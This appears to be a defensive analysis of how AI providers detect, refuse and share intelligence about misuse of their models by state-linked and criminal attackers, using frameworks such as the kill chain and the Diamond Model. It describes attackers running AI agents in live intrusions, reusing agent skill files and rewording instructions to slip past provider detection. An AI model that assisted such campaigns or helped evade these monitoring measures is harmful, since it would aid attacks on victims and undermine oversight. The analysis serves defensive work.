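ATT&CK avoids the problem of order because it does not arrange actions in a fixed sequence, but it includes little about how an agent connects separate actions. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals to detect behaviour that ATT&CK did not cover at the time of their study, such as an agent carrying out many steps by itself or deciding mid-attack to change direction.

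The Diamond Model suits a provider's evidence better. Its basic unit is a single event, in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Analysts draw these four features as the corners of a diamond, fill in what they know, and follow connections to find the rest. For example, they might trace a malicious program to the server it contacts, and from that server to other victims.

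When a user asks for malware, a provider may know the capability in detail and something about the adversary, but have nothing to put in the diagram's infrastructure and victim corners. If the user runs an agent against a live network, the agent's commands may fill in all four corners. Gaps are obvious in the diagram but can be missed when activity is labeled only with a kill-chain stage.

Caltagirone and colleagues link events into an "activity thread", a graph in which each arrow means that one event made another possible. Arrows can run backwards to an earlier phase or across to another victim, so the graph could represent the three agents in the turbine example. They also label each arrow as fact or hypothesis and give it a confidence level. These details would be useful for influence operations, where a provider often has a plan and a published post but can only guess what connects them.

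The Diamond Model of intrusion analysis was designed to complement the kill chain, and analysts can use the kill chain's seven stages as its phases. It only organises existing evidence, so a provider that uses it still depends on what attackers choose to send.

### Traces of each stage

Engel also complained that reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery were of no practical use to defenders, because they happen out of sight, where security staff cannot directly influence them. Tech Monitor reports a similar criticism of the first two stages. Engel advised defenders to concentrate on the seventh stage and look for intruders already inside. His company, LightCyber, worked on that kind of detection, so he had a commercial interest in this view, but the gap he described was real.

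For a provider, the criticism is nearly reversed. Attackers most readily use a model for research and tool-building, and the provider can refuse to do that work. The Diamond Model report says that monitoring an adversary directly is probably the most fruitful way to investigate, but is limited by the need for access. It gives the example of the FBI, which monitored the phone calls and modem traffic of a hacking group called the Phonemasters and learned the full scope of its operations. A provider has some access of this kind, without a wiretap, whenever an attacker uses its model.

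Campaigns run through an agent are the best argument for the premise. Anthropic saw GTG-20006 at work in every phase of its operations, probably in more detail than any one victim could have. No network defender in 2009 could have watched an attacker choose targets, build malware and sort stolen files.

The argument against carrying stage-by-stage detection over to a provider is that an attacker can avoid the provider's model at any stage. Suppose a group has an independent 50% chance of using a certain provider at each of the seven stages. It would then have about a 0.8% chance (0.5⁷) of using the provider at all seven, and about a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.5⁷) of using it at least once.

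On these numbers, almost no campaign would use the provider at every stage, but nearly all would use it at some stage. The second estimate is too high because a group's choices about whether to use the provider at each stage are not independent. Groups that run their own models for secrecy are likely to do so throughout the sensitive part of their work. If half of all groups avoid the provider entirely and the other half use it for everything, the chance of contact with at least one stage falls to 50%.

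Stage-by-stage detection does not generally carry over to a provider. It comes close in one kind of campaign, where the attacker gives most of the work to an agent on a single provider's model.

### What a refusal achieves

Even in a company's network, breaking one stage stops only one attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a series of example attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover an exploit they have no protection against. In March the attacker packs and delivers the same exploit in a new way, which gets past the older detections, but another defence stops the attempt. By June the defenders have protection at several stages. They stop every attempt, but they need to keep adding defences because the attacker keeps coming back.

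Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish victims of opportunity from victims of interest to explain why some attackers return after losing access and others don't. A victim of opportunity is replaceable, so the attacker may not even notice the loss. A victim of interest has something the attacker cannot easily get elsewhere. They recall hackers who resisted technical measures until a phone call to their mothers stopped them. State-linked groups usually have victims of interest, and a provider is unlikely to have personal contacts it could use to stop them.

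A provider that breaks the chain by refusing a request disrupts the attack even less, because the attacker can do the refused work elsewhere, as the operators of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently did.

The refusal delayed the start of the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The user asked for the plan in mid-October, and OpenAI found accounts connected with the campaign that were active by 27 October. The refusal may also have lowered the campaign's quality, since ChatGPT might have caught the awkward Japanese in its first hashtag. But another model might have caught it too, and the campaign's audience was so small that better wording probably wouldn't have mattered much.

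The stronger reply is that the episode produced intelligence, a progress report that investigators could check. But this depended on the user returning after the refusal and on the account still being open. If OpenAI had banned the user on the day of the refusal, it would probably have learned much less. A provider sometimes has to choose between denying an attacker the model and learning what the attacker does next. Leaving the account open is easier to justify when the user wants help with the wording of a report than when an agent is copying a victim's files.

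The premise holds better when the model is running the attack. When Anthropic banned the accounts of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, the group immediately lost what Anthropic thought was the equivalent of about ten people. But it kept the program that directed the agent and any passwords it had already stolen, and it could still connect another model. Losing one provider might only have slowed a system like exploit_agent, which combined several models.

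One break by a provider can stop a session, and sometimes a live intrusion. It seldom stops a campaign.

### Six courses of action

The kill-chain paper took six courses of action from American military doctrine, giving defenders options besides blocking. Most of the six have some counterpart for a provider.

| Action | Examples from the 2011 paper | What a provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Intrusion detection systems, audit logs | Run classifiers and probes, link accounts |
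| Deny | Software patches, firewall rules | Refuse or block requests, ban accounts, require verification |
| Disrupt | Antivirus software that checks files as they arrive | Cut off an agent or a key during an attack |
| Degrade | Queues for incoming email, deliberately slow connections | Limit speed, or give less capable help |
| Deceive | Decoy systems, redirecting a backdoor's traffic | Give false answers, at a high risk to innocent users |
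| Destroy | None | None |

The main difference is that a network defender can often detect an attack from one malicious file or connection, while a provider can seldom establish misuse from a single request.

Providers can now disrupt an attack in progress. When attackers only asked for advice, there was little to interrupt, since the model finished each answer within seconds. If an agent needs the model to decide its next step, the provider can cut it off partway through an attack. A ban that comes just after the agent has created a hidden account still leaves the intruder a way back in.

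Safeguards made Zhipu's staff give up on copying Claude Fable, which is some evidence that degrading works. But the safeguards protected only Fable, not the models the staff turned to next.

Deception is much harder to transfer. A network defender can set up a decoy server that no employee has any reason to visit, so nearly everyone who connects to it is an intruder or has connected by mistake. A provider has no equivalent that only attackers would use. If it gave false answers to every account a detector flagged, many recipients would be security testers. A tester who is refused can apply for verified access, but one who is falsely told that a hospital's server is safe may leave it open to attack. False answers would also give other users a reason to distrust the model.

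GTG-1002 lost time to Claude's accidental errors, which suggests that deliberate deception could slow an attacker down, but a provider would still need a way to decide whom to deceive.

The column for destruction is empty even in the 2011 paper. A provider can close an account and delete the data stored there, but it cannot delete the malware, stolen files or written plans on the attacker's own machines. Those are usually what the attacker needs for the next attempt.

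### Instructions that attackers reuse

Hutchins and colleagues argued that anything an attacker repeats is a liability, whether the reason is convenience, preference or ignorance. AI agents strengthen this premise by giving attackers a practical reason to repeat themselves. A model does not by itself remember earlier sessions, so a group that wants consistent work has to supply its instructions again.

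Attackers save information and instructions for reuse in files that a coding agent loads. A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular kind of task, and a project memory file records what the agent should know the next time it starts. GTG-10007 kept target lists, stolen passwords, the state of each attack and standing orders in such files, and its members wrote a skill for decrypting the software of network appliances. When an agent loads a file like this, the contents pass through the provider's model. The provider may therefore receive the attacker's working instructions at the start of every session, whereas the Lockheed Martin team had to wait for an attacker to send the same backdoor again.

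Similarly, in several influence operations, Anthropic found that operators reused files of political doctrine "almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions". Some also kept shared lists of forbidden words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. Because the people producing the content drew on the same files, they did not need to coordinate or even know one another. The shared files may be the only connection between them that an investigator can see.

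The format of a request can repeat too. The French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites demanded the same data structure, exact character limits and three or four internal links for every article. Changing the topic or political side would not hide that pattern. After banning the Russian-speaking operator of the radio campaign in Bangui, Anthropic built automated detections based on the operation's habits to catch similar operations.

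Indicators can also stay useful for years. The Chinese user who reported on the Takaichi campaign mentioned a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to the Chinese influence operation Spamouflage in May 2024. The match connected a new account to activity that investigators already knew about.

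However, text is easy to change. A group could ask a model to reword its instructions before each session, much as GTG-20006 had agents rebuild its malware, and a search for exact copies would then fail.

An attacker who rewords everything may still work in the same order, toward the same kind of target. The Diamond Model calls this pattern of events an adversary process, and it can match even when other events come between its steps. The report's example starts with a web search for a company's network administrator, followed by an email with a malicious attachment, then a particular exploit, and finally a certain type of message from the infected machine. The attacker can repeat this sequence without reusing an address or a file. A provider could look for similar sequences in agent sessions, but it would need records long enough to contain them.

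A match can also mislead. Attackers and legitimate testers both use public frameworks such as PentAGI, so two accounts with identical instructions may be unrelated users who downloaded the same framework. One operator in Anthropic's influence cases was preparing a course to teach the workflow to others, and its graduates would presumably work in similar ways even if they had different employers. A shared file is good evidence that two accounts use the same method, but it is evidence of the same actor only if few other people could have the file.

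With that caution, the premise carries over. It works best for habits that are rare and hard to change, and only while the attacker keeps returning to the same provider or one that shares its findings.

### Time for whom?

Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to move detection to earlier stages, before the attacker's code runs. A provider seems well placed to do this, because it may find propagandists while they are still writing, or a group developing exploits it has not yet used. GTG-10007's research on network appliances ran for at least a month, which gave Anthropic far more time than the last few hours of an intrusion would have.

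Engel also wrote in 2014 that the first six stages take relatively little time and that the seventh can take months. With agents, preparation may instead take weeks, while the login and theft are over in an afternoon. That makes early detection more valuable to a provider and makes Engel's advice to concentrate on the last stage riskier.

A provider that waits for a second signal may lose the time it gained by detecting the first one early. When agents attack many targets in parallel, whether detection is early also depends on the target. The provider may detect reconnaissance against one company when the same agents have already stolen from another.

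GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, stole AI keys from one company and then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It had found a method that worked once and repeated it with small changes. If the attacks were evenly spaced, one came about every three hours. At that rate, a provider that needed a full day to detect and stop the campaign would have been too late for seven or eight companies but could still have protected the other 22 or so.

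Early detection can therefore still save time for later victims when it is too late to do so for the first. A provider that judges itself only by whether it prevented the first theft would undervalue this. It would also be a mistake to count a ban as early because it came soon after the account opened if the agents had already finished with several victims.

### Counting an attacker's costs

The 2011 paper left it to later research to model the costs and benefits of an intrusion for the intruder. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, takes up a version of this problem by using attack chains to find where an AI model would make an attack cheaper. The tests take place in a laboratory before or after a model's release, so they don't depend on catching an attacker.

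The authors argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of steps that used to require rare skills or months of work. They compare their method to the measurement of inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods, and the framework tracks the cost of a basket of typical attacks. It has four stages:

1. Choose the basket. The team drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real incidents. They settled on seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks through unknown flaws.
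2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the steps that cost attackers the most time, effort or skill. The team used Mandiant's data on past intrusions and asked experts to estimate relative costs.
3. Design tests for those steps, with measures such as time taken, success rate and the ease of repeating the task on other targets.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower costs.

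In the first results, from early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, with up to 30 commands for each. It succeeded in 40% of tests of operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those that involved exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in commands or repeated a failing approach. By late 2026, exploit_agent was turning new software patches into working exploits without human involvement. The low exploitation score applied to one model at one time, which shows why the evaluation was meant to be repeated.

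A model that speeds up the most time-consuming part of an attack may help an attacker more than one that speeds up many smaller tasks. Suppose an attack takes 300 hours of skilled work, 200 of them to develop an exploit and 100 for everything else. A model that halves the time for everything except exploit development reduces the total to 250 hours. A model that helps only with exploit development, but cuts that time by 90%, reduces the total to 120 hours.

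The same arithmetic can measure the effect of a refusal. Rodriguez and colleagues propose judging defences by the burden they place on attackers. If a provider refuses to help with the exploit and the attacker has no other model, the total rises from 120 hours back to 300. But if a downloadable model can cut the exploit work by 80%, to 40 hours, the attack takes 140 hours and the refusal adds only 20. Counting the added hours is a more useful way to judge a refusal than asking whether it stopped the attack, and it shows how quickly good alternatives reduce a refusal's value.

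The approach avoids several objections to the kill chain. Costs can be added in any order, so loops and parallel work cause fewer problems, and a stage that the attacker skips adds nothing to the total. The provider doesn't need contact with the attacker, a record of the exchange or a way to tell an attacker from a tester. Defenders can also use the results to decide which steps to make more expensive again, or to rehearse against a realistic simulation of an attacker who uses AI.

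Part of the basket of attacks comes from misuse that Google detected, so it may give too little weight to attacks by people who avoided Gemini or escaped notice. The basket also favours attacks that seemed likely to benefit from AI, which is sensible for finding risks but makes it a poor sample of all attacks. If exploits become cheap, groups that used to rely on phishing may switch to them, and last year's basket will no longer represent those groups. The framework allows for updates, but someone has to notice the switch first.

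An attacker's effort is hardest to measure between the stages, in the kind of orchestration that set GTG-1002 apart. A person who runs an attack by hand has to read each result, decide what it means and pass it to the next tool. An agent can save much of that time even if it is no better than existing software at any single step. The DeepMind benchmark includes some simulated networks that require several skills together, but a stage-by-stage score could still leave out much of the time saved.

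## Combining what different defenders see

An AI provider that cannot confirm alone that a stage of an attack took place can sometimes do so with another organisation's help. The provider may have the draft of a phishing email, while an email company knows whether anyone sent it and the recipient knows whether the link worked. OpenAI investigators quoted by CyberScoop in 2024 had found that attackers mostly used the company's models in the middle of their work, after they had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished posts or malware. Attackers have since used AI agents during live intrusions, which lets providers see some of that activity, but other organisations still hold much of the evidence about what happens before and after.

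### Who can see which stage

The table gives rough judgements of how often each kind of observer can see each stage, based on the public cases. The column for AI providers assumes that the attacker uses the provider's model for that stage.

| Stage | AI provider | Cloud and email companies | Social media companies | Security firms | Victims | Civil-society investigators | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
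| Reconnaissance | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Tool-building | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Delivery | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Exploitation and installation | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Command and control | Sometimes | Often | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
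| Theft | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Planning propaganda | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Publishing propaganda | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Threats and arrests offline | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often | Sometimes |

Cloud and email companies run the mailboxes, sign-in pages and rented servers that attackers use. Security firms may encounter the same attacker at several clients. Civil-society investigators can interview people and trace money, which an AI company can't do from its own records. Governments can demand records from companies and spy on attackers, so they may see any stage of an attack, but they publish little of what they find.

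A defender can see a stage of an operation and still not recognise it. A social media company, for example, hosts every fake account on its platform, including the ones it mistakes for real people.

### Three views of the hotel WiFi attacks

The attacks on hotel guests by GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor, show how much defenders can learn by combining what each of them sees. The security company ReliaQuest found that, on the affected networks, the gateway guests signed in through also told their devices where to find each website, so anyone who controlled it could send guests to fake ones (The Hacker News, 2026).

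Microsoft could follow the attack onto guests' devices and into their online accounts. Its findings, published on 31 July, include an analysis of the malware and the control panel the attackers used to run it (Microsoft, 2026). But Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the WiFi networks. Many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems, so Microsoft thought the attackers might have reached services that several venues shared.

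Anthropic's September report supports that suspicion, since the actor used administrators' credentials at companies that run hotel WiFi to redirect guests' traffic. Anthropic also named the actor's malware for Android and iOS, whereas Microsoft had seen only signs that Android users might be targets.

Some details match closely. Microsoft found that the main backdoor appeared on victims' computers as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the actor's Windows malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". These are probably two names for the same program. Microsoft also suspected that another program had been written with AI because its code contained detailed comments, and Anthropic had records of the actor using Claude to modify and rebuild malware.

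However, the two reports are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, and Anthropic cited Microsoft's report in its own. Their agreement on who was responsible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. The evidence of what happened is stronger, because Microsoft had malware from the attacks and Anthropic had records of the actor's work.

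### Tips and corrections

INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence networks, gave Anthropic the tip that started its investigation of the radio operation in Bangui, and they independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic had the operator's scripts and staff contracts, but its records were very unlikely to show who paid for the station in 2017, years before Claude existed.

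AI companies also share tips with each other. OpenAI noticed a banned actor returning to its platform and told Anthropic, which then found the Kenyan operation that produced political posts in batches of 50. Anthropic banned the account and built tools to detect the operation's habits. Without the tip, each company might have treated the actor as a problem only on its own service.

A public report can serve the same purpose. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed reporting made it possible to link an operation on Claude to the actor behind A2Z. This is a good reason to publish specific evidence, since a general warning about propaganda would not have let OpenAI recognise an actor it already knew.

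Outsiders sometimes correct a provider's conclusions. OpenAI originally put Stop News, a Russian-origin operation, in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Research by the French agency VIGINUM and others showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add articles to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then revised its rating.

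In one surveillance case, journalists and a provider each had part of the evidence. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a sales brochure from leaked Colombian military files to describe a product made by the surveillance company S2T. Three years later, Anthropic banned an account used to build a platform with closely matching features, apparently for S2T. The brochure also described later steps, such as entering private chat groups and breaking into devices. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used those steps against real targets. A company may exaggerate in a brochure, so evidence that someone was building such a system was a useful check on the journalists' report.

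A provider may also see how attackers react to another company's ban. After WhatsApp removed groups that Cambodian scammers used for fake investment advice, the scammers had ChatGPT write messages that blamed a competitor for falsely reporting them. OpenAI could see the scammers preparing this excuse, but WhatsApp could not.

Google can combine Gemini records with what Mandiant learns from incident response, without asking another company. Users have made propaganda with Gemini, and even with both sources Google had not found any of it in circulation by May 2026. Some users were producing material for printed posters, which would be hard to find online.

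### What defenders can pass on

Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks listed six internet addresses, four domains and two file hashes. Microsoft had first seen one of the addresses on 27 February, so other companies could search five months of their records for earlier contact.

| Information | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address or domain | The servers in the hotel attacks | Innocent people may use the same address |
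| File trait | The hash of a malicious program | Useless once the attacker rebuilds the program |
| Behaviour pattern | A new program file soon after a device joins guest WiFi | Ordinary downloads match too |
| Account detail | An email address used for both ChatGPT and phishing | Identifies a person, who may be innocent |

The operators of the hotel campaign could send new server addresses to infected computers and build altered copies of their malware from the control panel. Behaviour is harder to change than addresses or files. Microsoft published a search for program files that appear within two minutes of a device joining a guest network, and warned that some matches would be harmless.

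Other indicators are useful because very few people could have the same one. Anthropic published a web hosting identifier that ties the French advertising agency's supposedly independent fake news sites to one account.

An indicator that many people share can mislead. In two of the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases, Anthropic saw users connect through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, which many unrelated customers may also use. Suppose that 2,000 customers of another provider use that exit point and four of them work for the police. If that provider searched only for the exit point's address, 0.2% of the accounts it found would belong to the police users. Suppose also that an unusual report template appears in the records of three of the four police users and one in 500 of the others. Searching for both the address and the template would find about seven accounts, three of them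 belonging to police users.

Mistakes about who is responsible can also spread between companies. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest linked APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, to a hotel campaign similar to the one Microsoft described. Microsoft attributed the campaign it described to part of Midnight Blizzard, which American and British authorities connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but acknowledged that the methods resembled those of an earlier APT28 operation. A company that copied either name into its own records might then look for the wrong group's habits.

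OpenAI was more cautious about the Korean-speaking users it banned in 2025. Their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described, and their language and working hours were consistent with North Korea. OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity. If it had just repeated the usual attribution, readers might have mistaken one company's judgement for two independent ones.

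### An agreement between AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main formal arrangement for sharing information between AI companies. Its executive director told Congress in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent about a year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

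The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, including ways to talk it out of its safety rules.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

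These categories do not fit state-linked misuse very well. Someone who attacks others with a stolen API key clearly counts as a threat, but a propagandist who opens an ordinary account and asks for 50 political posts may not fit any of the three. It is therefore unclear whether the agreement would cover a tip like the one about Kenya.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety measures. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member AI companies. The update does not report how many exchanges took place or whether any exposed an attacker.

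In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. Copying threatens the companies' own business directly, so they have a stronger commercial reason to cooperate against it than against attacks on other people's networks.

Competition law is one reason for the careful drafting. Rivals may warn one another about an attacker, but an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like an illegal boycott. The Forum says that its system ensures compliance with competition law and protects trade secrets. The need for secrecy also limits sharing, because attackers can learn what defenders know from a detailed public warning. The Forum plans to share some tools only privately for a similar reason.

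### The American law on sharing

A company that wrongly reports a customer may face a lawsuit. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk for information about cyber threats. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Act protects against liability and antitrust claims, restricts public-records requests for the shared information, and limits how regulators may use it. Mondaq adds that the protection covers sharing between companies as well as with the government, and that the law includes privacy safeguards.

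The Act has lapsed twice, for six weeks in autumn 2025 and for a shorter period at the start of February 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). A temporary measure now keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

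Renewing the Act would still leave some legal risks. It protects sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, which should cover information about the servers in the hotel attacks but probably not a list of accounts that only post propaganda. European data protection law also requires a legal basis for passing on personal data. Protecting a network can qualify, but the company must weigh that purpose against the rights of the person concerned. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing.

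### Duties to report

Governments could learn through incident-reporting laws about misuse that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, but few of the cases described so far would meet the laws' reporting thresholds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. For misuse by outsiders, the relevant category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acted without meaningful human oversight.

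GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that ran Claude as an agent, would meet neither the oversight condition nor the harm threshold. People approved its main steps, and nobody has reported harm on that scale. A fully automated system like exploit_agent could meet the oversight condition, but the known attacks on French websites would not meet the harm threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but defines incidents similarly.

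The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering these discoveries. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to people or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days. GTG-20006's thefts from European organisations might qualify, but the list of ten Chinese citizens that Claude produced for a police academy student probably would not.

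None of these laws requires a report simply because a user appears to work for a foreign government. A provider that finds a spy or a propagandist usually decides for itself whom to tell. A duty to report every suspicion would overwhelm authorities with false alarms about security testers, but a duty to report only confirmed intrusions would avoid most of them.

### The privacy objection

Better detection tends to require keeping records longer, linking more accounts and sharing more information, all of which expose innocent users. People tell chatbots about their health, work and politics. A journalist who studies propaganda may submit the same texts as a propagandist. If a provider wrongly gives that journalist's name to several companies and a government, it cannot be sure that they will all delete it.

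In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. If a detector flagged both kinds of conversation at the same rate, up to three quarters of its alarms would come from people trying to protect themselves.

Government access makes the objection more serious. The Chinese security services in Anthropic's cases were already compiling files on critics at home and abroad. A shared collection of chatbot conversations would be valuable to such an agency, whether it got it through a court or by theft.

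Companies can meet part of this objection by sharing less. A defender needs only a malicious server's address to block it, not the conversation in which somebody wrote the malware. Microsoft's twelve indicators from the hotel attacks contain no customer messages. Automated checks on data that the customer stores can also reduce how much a provider's staff read.

Supporters of monitoring also point out that attackers invade other people's privacy. The malware in the hotel attacks could switch on a guest's webcam and microphone, and the ten people on the police academy student's list had no way to object to what Claude wrote about them. These harms are a good reason to investigate an account after a strong warning sign, but not to give governments routine access to conversations, since nearly all conversations are unrelated to any attack.

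The objection has little force against sharing server addresses and file hashes. Account details are harder, because an email address can connect two companies' records of the same attacker but can also expose an innocent person. A provider could limit the damage by having an investigator review the evidence before it shares such details, and by telling every recipient if the match turns out to be wrong.
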